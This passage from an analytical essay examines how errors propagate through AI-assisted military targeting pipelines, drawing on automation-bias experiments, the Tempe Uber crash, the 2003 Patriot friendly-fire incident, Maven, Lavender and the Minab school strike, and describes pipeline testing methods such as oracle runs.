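Testing a reviewer on ordinary vehicles won't show how often they reject false nominations, because these are lookalikes that two models have already misidentified, and the reviewer usually judges them from the same image. The dermatologists also did much worse on the skin images that all five networks had misclassified.

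The label on the screen adds to the problem because people tend to rely on automation more than its accuracy justifies, which is called automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of it. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong output, for instance by approving a shed roof because the box around it is labeled "launcher". In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the automation raised no alert. The ten launchers that the models lost in the survey can only lead to omissions, so even a perfect reviewer of the list can't raise recall above 90%.

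Accurate models can make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of earlier experiments, which found that people made more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. In a pipeline, this could cancel much of the benefit of a better classifier. Suppose a better classifier cuts the false nominations from 198 to 50, but reviewers, who now find most labels correct, reject only 30% of the false ones instead of 80%. The approved list then contains 35 false targets instead of 40. The drop from 80% to 30% is invented and deliberately steep, but a smaller drop would still offset part of the improvement.

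### Aircraft identification at West Point

The most direct military evidence comes from an experiment that Kahn and colleagues ran in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They could tell the two apart by three features, such as the shape of the tail. After the cadet answered, an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" recommended an answer, and the cadet could switch. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and in some rounds there was none. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

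In the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to settle the answer, cadets switched to the AI's wrong advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for factors such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. Cadets switched almost twice as often for an AI with "extensive testing and training" as for one still in testing, while the public switched at nearly the same rate for both.

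The 8% error rate counts only cases where cadets gave up a right answer for the machine's wrong one. It leaves out cases where they had already made the same mistake as the machine, so it doesn't mean that cadets would reject 92% of false nominations. In untimed practice rounds, cadets got 77% right. If they did as well in the real rounds, they would have already agreed with about 23% of the wrong recommendations. Together with the 8%, this means about 31% of the machine's errors would have survived, so review would have removed about 69%.

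The same problem affects the study's other main result, that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials and the public in 45%. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, but it probably includes many cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer. Roughly half of the 516 trials must have had correct advice, and in 229 of those the cadet didn't switch. If 77% of initial answers were correct, the cadet was already right in about 200 of those 229 trials. In the 60 or so trials where the advice was correct and the cadet began with the wrong answer, the cadet accepted the correction about half the time.

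Combined, these rough figures give a reviewer who rejects 69% of false nominations and 12% of true ones. In the running example, this reviewer would approve about 80 launchers and 60 other objects, for a precision of about 57%.

That is probably optimistic for a real targeting cell. The cadets gave an initial answer before they saw the advice, whereas a Maven user sees the yellow box from the start. The survey took about 12 minutes, so it can't show how people perform six hours into a shift. It also couldn't measure errors of omission, because cadets who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. But working analysts have far more training than cadets, and they often have more than one image to examine.

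The comparison with the public is weaker than it looks because the public sample may have been guessing. They got 52% right during practice on a two-way choice, where guessing would get about 50%, and people who are guessing have little reason to defend their answers. But the gap persisted after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so guessing may not explain all of it.

### Who follows the advice?

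The public sample came from an earlier, much larger run of the experiment. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the task, with ten aircraft per person, to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants changed their answer 23% of the time when they received advice.

People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change their answer on an AI's advice. Their estimated chance of switching was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background in AI and 16% for those with the most. People who misidentified all five practice aircraft switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who identified all five correctly. The skilled group followed a well-tested AI more often (about 20%) than one still in testing (16%), while the unskilled group followed both equally.

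Switching isn't an error in itself, since half the advice was right. Among people with low practice scores, those with more background in AI used the advice better. The share of switches that corrected a mistake rose with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%.

In the experiment, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch their answer on an AI's advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds had both shorter time limits and more heavily hidden aircraft, so the increase can't be attributed to time pressure alone. Relying on advice is also reasonable when the feature that would determine the answer is hidden.

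### When do people correct the machine?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is how targeting review is supposed to work.

One set of experiments in the collection shows how differently the same arrangement can turn out. The researchers used the same interface, the same pool of participants and a model that was 73% accurate on both of these tasks:

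| Task | Model alone | People alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

The model alone got 27 out of 100 bird photographs wrong, and human review cut that to 10. It also got 27 out of 100 hotel reviews wrong, but human review raised that to 31. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people need to be good at a task themselves to tell when to trust the model.

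The pooled results follow the same pattern. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI alone was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

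A follow-up by the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and draws on 420 mostly newer papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, but again did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, this time by 0.35. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though the analysis can't show that this division of labor was the cause. The team used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, and warns that errors at early stages can affect all the later ones.

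Given these findings, two official claims about military AI are hard to reconcile: that human judgment catches the models' mistakes, and that AI is often more accurate than an analyst alone, as Stanley told Congress. If the models are better than analysts at telling launchers from trucks, the experiments imply that giving a person the final decision will, on average, make the answers less accurate.

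A targeting reviewer also has to answer questions that the model can't, such as whether a truck is carrying flour or whether the people around it are civilians queuing for water. Review probably adds more when the reviewer contributes something the model never had than when both examine the same 800 pixels.

### Safeguard or formality?

US policy relies on the reviewer. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but, in that phrase, sets no minimum time per target and no acceptable error rate. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, argued in a letter to the armed services committees that federal law doesn't clearly require real human control either. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026 would leave the final decision on lethal force to people.

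Target lists raise a separate problem because the directive was written for weapons. The House Armed Services Committee is concerned about AI-generated target lists and wants the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

The argument for relying on a human reviewer is that a model with 31% precision is tolerable if it only makes suggestions, because a person can check other sources, apply the law and refuse. The West Point results give this some support, since most cadets who had the right answer kept it when the machine disagreed. Governments that take this position have also acknowledged automation bias. A political declaration on military AI, endorsed by nearly 60 countries and quoted by Kahn and colleagues, urges states to train users "to mitigate the risk of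 automation bias".

Supporters of faster targeting add that speed has military value of its own. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) grants that the case for autonomy is serious, because AI can handle more information than any human team and lets a force decide faster than its enemy. For example, a launcher that drives away while an analyst is still checking it can fire the next day.

Critics argued the opposite on September 16, 2026, at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's congressional hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university ethics center, and the witness list included nobody from the Defense Department.

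Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an illustrated account of a fictional strike, argues that militaries want decisions faster than analysts can process the volume of data, so they rely more on AI and human oversight steadily disappears. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) notes that militaries are also using AI in decisions about how to weigh expected harm to civilians. Some of the material a reviewer might use to check a nomination would then also come from models.

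Whether volume makes review a formality depends on how many people share the work. The campaign against Iran struck about 340 targets a day. The number of reviewers is not public, but about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps have used Maven to match a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. If 20 people each worked eight hours a day and did nothing but review, they would have 28 minutes for each of 340 targets. If only 31% of nominations were real targets and the reviewers caught every false one, they would have to examine about 1,100 nominations to approve 340, with less than nine minutes for each nomination.

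Nine minutes is enough to rewatch a video, but probably not enough to find a second source or ask whether a database entry is out of date. The models save analysts a lot of searching, and a commander could use that time for review, but not if the armed force has already used it to cut staff or increase the number of targets per day.

Experiments on individuals also cannot test some of the critics' concerns. Kahn and colleagues point out that a military could instruct personnel, through standing procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. A reviewer who followed such a procedure would let false nominations through without showing any personal bias.

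Analysts' skill could also decline. In the pooled experiments, people improved on the machine's results when they were better than it at the task. Analysts who rarely identify vehicles unaided may not stay better than the machine. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft provision that would make the Pentagon assess how AI use affects "essential warfighter skills".

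### Which records would decide it?

An approval rate doesn't show how many errors human review removes. If reviewers approve 95% of nominations, the models may be excellent or the reviewers may be approving them without checking. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) sets out what lawmakers should ask the Defense Department about AI targeting and civilian protection. On human review, the most useful answers would be numbers that few outsiders think to request.

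One measure of human review is the share of known false nominations that reviewers reject. In an exercise, trainers could add objects that resemble launchers to the queue at the normal pace and count how many the reviewers catch. They could then repeat the test with real launchers and count how many the reviewers wrongly reject. Half the reviewers could record a verdict before seeing the classifier's label and half after, to measure how much the label affects their decisions.

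For each nomination in live operations, militaries could record how long the reviewer spent on it, whether the reviewer opened any other source, and what later evidence showed about the target. Someone would also have to search a random sample of footage in which the models flagged nothing, because the statistics would otherwise omit the launchers that everyone missed.

The most informative test would vary reviewers' workload and measure how many planted errors they catch. If they still catch 80% when the queue doubles with no added staff, the critics are wrong that speed undermines review, at least for that unit at that pace. If the rate falls toward 30%, a reviewer's approval adds little to the model's label.

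## What do documented failures show?

No armed force has published a test like that, so most public evidence on how errors move through real systems comes from accidents. The two best-documented accidents are a 2018 self-driving car crash and the 2003 shooting down of a British aircraft. Neither involved an AI targeting system, but official investigators examined the equipment and published their findings. Evidence on the newer targeting cases comes largely from journalists' anonymous sources.

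### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's data and described the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019).

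The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software tracked her until the crash. The software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", but it never classified her as a pedestrian. In the table, the first label comes from the radar and the rest from the lidar, a laser scanner. The distances are estimates based on the logged speeds.

| Seconds before impact | Metres from impact | Label | Predicted path |
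|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 110 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 100 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | 80 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | 75 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 75 to 50 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 50 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | 50 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 30 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
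| 1.2 | 20 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The first wrong output was the label "vehicle", but the damage came from how the next stage used the labels. The wrong label alone need not have been fatal, because a car should avoid hitting a vehicle too. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software predicted an object's path from its typical goal (a vehicle usually follows its lane) and its earlier positions. When the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions.

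A single position doesn't show speed or direction. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second covers about 1.5 metres in the 1.1 seconds that the label kept alternating, which is enough to show where they are heading. But each new label made the software discard the earlier positions and start again, usually by treating the object as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for the software to build up some history, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian.

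The car's software classified a woman as a stationary object and, 1.5 seconds before impact, planned to steer around her to the right. She was walking from left to right, so the plan would have taken the car into her path. The plan became impossible to carry out 0.3 seconds later.

Even a fairly late correct prediction could have prevented the crash. By a rough calculation, the car needed about 42 metres to stop within the braking limits Uber had set. It was about 50 metres from her when the software first labelled her a bicycle.

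Uber's self-driving software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, but here the delay made the consequences of a real hazard worse. The delay was also meant to give the human operator time to take over, but no alert sounded when it began. After it ended, the software classified the crash as unavoidable and started only a gentle slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

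The operator had been looking down toward her phone until about a second before impact. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at 39 mph. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also blamed Uber's weak safety culture. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking, which removed an independent check on Uber's own software.

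No sensor or system reported a failure during the trip. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. The published timeline doesn't include the confidence scores behind the labels, or how often labels alternated for objects the car passed safely.

### A Tornado classified as a missile

In the early hours of March 23, 2003, local time, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. Patriot is a ground-based air and missile defense system whose software classified threats by programmed rules, not with a trained model. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) presents the British inquiry's findings.

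The battery was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar began tracking the Tornado, which had just started its descent toward its base. The crew's screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, the crew fired.

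The Patriot's radar tracked a real aircraft, a Tornado, and the system's first error was to classify it as an anti-radiation missile. The classification rules covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide and were so broad that a descending Tornado fitted them. The inquiry concluded that the rules should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The lack of an IFF reply was one of the criteria for identifying a hostile missile. But a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply either. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the crew had no warning of it. The ground crew had checked the system before the engines started, and a British air defence unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged no fault. Yet the inquiry found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any IFF signal during the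 mission.

All coalition aircraft also used a second IFF mode, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for it, which the inquiry counted as a contributory factor. If a power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole transponder, however, the second mode might have failed too.

The Patriot crew were the last check on the label, but they had little basis for contradicting it. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a radio relay with another battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, with little focus on recognizing false alarms. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Another minute of tracking might have been enough, but the crew believed from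 the label that they had to act immediately.

The US and British investigations stressed different links in this chain. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed procedures. Hansard (2004) records that the British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of them about the Patriot and how its crew operated it, and that a minister told Parliament no single cause was to blame. Both accounts accept that the transponder failed. In Central Command's version, the Patriot's mistake was an error passed on from the transponder, but the missing reply led to a missile launch because the rules were broad.

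A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board (2005), reviewed Patriot's performance across the whole war. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, eight successfully and the ninth probably so. They also fired on two friendly aircraft, the Tornado and an American aircraft that Patriot classified as a ballistic missile.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly flight in 20,000. With 60 Patriot units in the field, the panel estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so the error rate per observation was even lower. But two of those eleven targets, or 18%, were friendly. As in the survey for launchers, the base rate explains the difference, since there were over 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

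The panel said the system's largely automatic operation was poorly suited to that kind of airspace and recommended more operator control. It also said there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents. The full report is classified.

### How often does Maven identify objects correctly?

Maven's models identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán ensombrece el impulso* (UNDEF), an article republished by Argentina's defence university. Bloomberg had reported the same figures in 2024 and said that Maven's rate fell below 30% in snow. There are no later public figures.

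The 60% doesn't distinguish objects that Maven missed from objects that it mislabelled, and gives no count of false alarms. Even if it is simply the share of real targets that Maven finds, its effect depends on how the software and the analysts divide the work. Here is how many of 100 targets they would find, if their errors are independent and snow doesn't affect the analysts at all, which is generous to them:

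| Arrangement | Clear weather | Snow (Maven at 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maven alone | 60 | 30 |
| Analysts check only what Maven finds | 50 | 25 |
| Analysts search everything without Maven | 84 | 84 |
| Both search everything, and either can nominate | 94 | 89 |

A detector can be much worse than an analyst and still help as a second searcher, but it does a lot of damage when analysts see only what it flags.

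Image models have improved since 2024, and Maven may now do far better than 60%. Weather remains a concern because a model with high average accuracy can still fail most of the time in some conditions.

### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. According to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Helicopter fire killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press.

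Maven's part in this became public only in 2026, in *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. If her account is right, the detection itself was correct, because Maven reported a vehicle that was there and that people had missed. A test of the detector would count this as a success.

If the men were civilians, the first error was judging the vehicle to be a threat. Public accounts don't establish whether a model had labelled the vehicle as hostile, what the commander saw, or whether anyone looked for another explanation. A detector with better recall gives the later stages more objects to classify, and this vehicle had to be classified during a raid.

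The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results, so it has not officially acknowledged an error that could be traced.

### Somalia after December 2017

Maven also arrived in Somalia in December 2017, at an airbase that US special forces used. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the casualty-recording group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) reports that civilian harm from US strikes increased when the software was introduced, and finds no evidence that the software reduced it.

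But in March 2017 President Trump had also declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which gave commanders more freedom to strike and relaxed the rules meant to protect civilians. US Africa Command counted 35 strikes in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. If the risk to civilians per strike had stayed the same, the increase in strikes alone would have raised civilian deaths by 80% between 2017 and 2019.

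Dividing deaths by strikes would account for the number of strikes but not for the looser rules. If commanders are allowed to attack people the old rules protected, civilian deaths per strike can rise even when the software makes no errors. The Maven official in charge of integrating the software in Somalia told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars of the time.

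To separate the effect of Maven from the effect of the rules, researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven, and that information is classified. If they had it, they could compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months, but the comparison could still be misleading if commanders used the software on harder targets.

For now, the Somali record is stronger evidence against the claim that Maven made strikes safer than for the claim that it made them more dangerous. If Maven had improved targeting enough to outweigh the looser rules, harm would have fallen, but it rose. The figures are consistent with a smaller improvement or a small deterioration. Targeting in Somalia was already unreliable before the software arrived. A US strike there in September 2016 killed up to 22 members of friendly forces.

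### Lavender

The most quoted error rate for an AI targeting system comes from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. It described a system called Lavender that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group and had marked as many as 37,000 of them as suspected militants. According to the officers, the army approved wide use of the system after intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found that about 90% belonged to Hamas.

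If that 90% held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 of them were not militants. The staff sampled only people whom Lavender had already marked, so the figure measures precision and doesn't show how many militants the system missed. It would also depend on the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative, which the officers said the army kept changing.

The reported mistakes look like the ones we would expect from the earlier sections. Lavender marked police and civil defence workers, whose communications resembled those of militants. It also marked people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people who used a phone that a militant had once owned. In the phone cases, the classifier could be working properly on a record that linked the device to the wrong person. One source said that the training data included some civil defence workers labelled as Hamas operatives,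 so checking Lavender's output against the same definition would not have caught those errors.

Later stages reportedly removed few of these mistakes. Officers described spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was male. A separate system then alerted them when a marked man entered his family home. It added its own errors, because some men had left by the time the bomb fell. If 90% of those marked were militants and, say, 80% of them were still at home, only 72% of the strikes would hit a house with a militant inside. (The 80% is invented.)

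The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that its analysts must examine each target independently. No public document settles the dispute. The 10% figure comes from anonymous officers, and neither the sample results nor the checkers' criteria have been published. The figure might be too low for the war as a whole if the army later lowered the threshold.

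### The school at Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a US strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission later counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and said two cruise missiles had hit the school, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher, including the Philadelphia Inquirer's (2026) report of at least 175 dead.

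The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images in which a wall separating the school from the compound appears between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website.

US military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, according to people involved in the internal review who spoke to Bloomberg. This is the earliest error that anyone has reported. The record may have been correct when first entered, before the building changed use.

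At least one analyst recorded changes at the site years before the strike, but the note was missed because the military's systems didn't communicate with each other, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The pipeline contained the information needed to correct the error but didn't deliver it to the people choosing targets.

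Later checks apparently relied on the same record. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials say the compound had probably been on a target list that the US had compiled over decades and military lawyers had reviewed. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike. If they had noticed something odd, they would normally have asked for computer vision software to compare new satellite images with old ones. But a reviewer with outdated information had little reason to find the site odd. The image comparison was the check most likely to reveal the error, and it is unclear whether anyone requested it. Bloomberg's sources also said that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, and linked this to staff cuts.

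Whether AI played a part is still in dispute. In March, officials told reporters that investigators had examined AI models and other software and thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error (Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*). Albergotti's sources blamed the people who built the target lists. In the autumn, however, Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had recommended the site for attack on the first day and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much.

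These accounts are more compatible than they seem, because an old record could have caused the mistake and Maven could still have passed it on with a recommendation attached. None of them alleges that a model misclassified an image of a school as a barracks. On these accounts, any error by Maven would be a propagated one, followed by automation bias among the people reading its output.

The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) reports that Pentagon officials insist Maven doesn't select targets independently. This is compatible with Bloomberg's account, since a recommendation isn't a decision. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, though this was not a finding of the inquiry.

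It is harder to judge whether Maven helped cause the strike than whether it was used in the process. If the site was already on a prewar list, commanders might well have attacked it without any software. But Maven may have reduced the time people had to question the target. Bloomberg's sources said it cut work on proposed target lists from hours in earlier conflicts to minutes.

The military's response suggests that it saw a weakness in the software as well as in the database. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, which can now flag inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence and help analysts tell military from civilian use. The military also added more public information about civilian activity around targets. But Maven still can't correct the authoritative database, so if someone dismisses a flag or doesn't follow it up, the wrong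 record stays in the database and later searches can return it.

The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By October 23 the Pentagon had published no findings, and Bloomberg had reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. The public therefore still doesn't know basic facts needed to trace the error, such as which record Maven used, how highly it ranked the site, and what the person who approved the strike had on the screen.

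### Has AI made targeting more accurate?

The 2024 figures for Maven don't support Stanley's claim to Congress that AI is often more accurate than an analyst. But they cover only object recognition, and the models have had more than two years to improve since then.

Albergotti argues that AI software would have been unlikely to make the Minab error, because it can take in far more information than a human-led system, and a closer look at satellite images or an internet search would have revealed the school. This is plausible, since even Iranian business listings showed the school. But somebody would have had to connect the software to those sources and run the search on every target. Maven was in use on the day, and the military added more public information and the new checks only afterwards.

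He also compares military AI to self-driving cars, which have fatal accidents but, he says, far fewer than human drivers. Researchers can compare crashes per mile for self-driving cars and human drivers. Nobody has published the equivalent for targeting, which would compare the share of wrong strikes with and without AI, against similar targets and under the same rules.

Barisha offers some evidence that software finds things people overlook. The claim that software speeds up targeting is also well supported. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. But finding more objects or ranking them faster does not make a target nomination more likely to be right.

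Lawfare argues that bad data probably led to the Minab strike and that AI lets bad data produce bad results faster and on a larger scale. The warning about scale is sound. If the error rate stays at 1%, an armed force that goes from nominating 50 targets a day to 340 goes from one wrong target every two days to more than three a day. But software that cut the error rate to a tenth of its old level would more than offset that increase. The evidence published so far can't show which of these cases is closer to the truth.

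### Can anyone get an error rate from accidents?

Calculating an error rate requires both the number of errors and the number of chances to make one. Patriot comes closest to having both, but its rate was one in 20,000 when measured against friendly flights and about one in five when measured against targets engaged. Lavender has a reported error rate but no published test. For Maven in Iran, there is a rough count of targets, 13,000, but no count of errors.

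Minab doesn't tell us how many of those 13,000 targets were wrong. One confirmed case is consistent with an error rate of 0.1%, which would mean 13 mistakes, or 5%, which would mean 650. Reporters and UN investigators learned so much about Minab because many children died in a building that satellite images and a website could identify. A missile that hit an empty warehouse listed as an arms depot would probably attract no investigation.

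Accidents are also an unrepresentative sample of errors because they include only those that got past every stage. A shed roof that the tracker drops, or a mislabelled truck that a reviewer corrects, never appears in an accident report. So five accidents in which the last human check failed don't show that human checks usually fail. The errors that were caught would be in the military's own logs, if it keeps them.

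The Tempe and Patriot investigations establish that errors spread through at least two mechanisms in real systems. In Tempe, a changed label made the next stage discard correct data about where a woman was walking. In Kuwait, a missing signal counted as evidence of a missile, and the resulting label gave the crew a reason not to wait for more information. Engineers can check a targeting pipeline for the same mechanisms without knowing how often those mechanisms cause harm.

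Misses are the hardest errors to study from documented failures. When a pipeline misses a launcher, there is no strike to investigate. If the launcher later fires, few people outside the military would learn whether a model had discarded it.

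## How is a whole pipeline tested, and a failure traced to its stage?

Unlike an accident investigator, a tester knows where every launcher is parked and can count the ones the pipeline missed. A tester can also save each stage's output and look up which stage lost them. Tests usually start with a single model and build up to the complete system:

| Test | What the testers run | What it shows about propagated errors |
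|---|---|---|
| Component | One model, on correct input | Nothing |
| Interface | Artificial messages sent to one stage | Errors caused by the format, timing or meaning of a message |
| Integration | Two or more connected stages | Errors that pass between those stages |
| End-to-end | Raw sensor data in, final list out | Their total effect, but not where they began |
| Operational | The complete system with its usual crew, databases and radios | Errors that come from outside the software or depend on people |

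A component test gives the classifier correctly cropped images, so it can reveal only primary errors.

Interface tests take little work because they need no footage, but they find only the problems that testers think to check for. If the camera's clock runs half a second behind the radar's, a truck driving at 15 metres a second appears 7.5 metres from its radar return, and the software may record two trucks. Testers can check for this by sending the fusion software two messages with mismatched times. Uber's engineers could have found the flaw behind the Tempe crash in a similar way, by sending the path-prediction software a track whose label changed halfway across the road.

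In an integration test, the classifier runs on the boxes the detector produces. The Lincoln Laboratory team used this kind of test to find that its classifier kept 93% of the camouflaged vehicles that reached it. If the ranking model isn't connected yet, the test can't show that a wrong label drops a launcher to 600th place.

An end-to-end test gives the figure a commander needs, but it doesn't show which stage lost a launcher that is missing from the final list. A test on recorded footage also leaves out the feedback from ranking to sensors. In flight, a false alarm could send the drone to the wrong valley, but recorded footage stays the same whatever the pipeline outputs. Testers need a simulator or a live flight to see that effect.

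Operational tests cover conditions that no software test includes. In Kuwait, the Patriot crew's communications equipment hadn't arrived, and the battery had no codes for the second identification mode. Similarly, a test with a freshly prepared database would not contain the old record at Minab. But operational tests are slow and expensive, so they usually produce too few cases to measure a low error rate.

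### Oracle runs, step by step

An oracle run narrows down where an error began by replacing a stage's real output with the correct answer. For a pipeline with just a detector and a classifier, it goes like this:

1. Run the pipeline normally on footage in which people have marked the correct boxes and labels, and save every output.
2. Replace the detector's boxes with the true ones and run the classifier again.
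3. Restore the detector's boxes and replace the classifier's labels with the true ones.
4. Replace both, to check that nothing else in the pipeline loses launchers.
5. Compare the runs launcher by launcher.

Suppose the footage contains 100 launchers and the pipeline normally reports 60 of them correctly. It reports 85 with true boxes, 80 with true labels and all 100 with both. The comparison might explain the 40 lost launchers as follows:

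| What went wrong | Launchers | Do true boxes fix it? | Do true labels fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector missed it | 17 | Yes | No |
| The detector missed it, and the classifier would have mislabelled it anyway | 3 | No | No |
| A bad box made the classifier mislabel it | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| The classifier mislabels it even in a true box | 12 | No | Yes |

Eight of the classifier's 20 mistakes on the launchers it received were propagated errors, which an average score can't show. Testers who knew only that using true boxes raised the total from 60 to 85 couldn't tell how many of the 25 additional launchers the detector had missed and how many it had framed badly.

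The two single replacements recover 25 and 20 launchers. These add up to more than the 40 that were missing because either replacement recovers the eight launchers with bad boxes, so those eight are counted twice. Three others need both replacements, so if a team perfected only the detector, those three would still be missed, as classifier errors.

Oracle runs require someone to mark the correct answer at every stage, but ranking may not have one, since two commanders can reasonably order the same targets differently. The score of 85 is an upper limit that no real detector would quite reach.

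### Oracle and cascaded scores in 2026

*PCFBench* (Chen, Shu and Ren, 2026) reports scores with correct inputs and scores with real inputs for a chain of four AI agents on a task unrelated to targeting. The agents look at images of an optical fibre with a pattern of tiny holes and suggest how to change it so that less light leaks out. The first agent identifies the type of fibre, the second estimates the leakage, the third explains the cause, and the fourth proposes a change.

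Each agent received the correct answers to the earlier steps in oracle mode and the earlier agents' own answers in cascaded mode. The researchers ran the chain with three models. A proposal counted as a success if it changed the fibre in the right direction by a reasonable amount.

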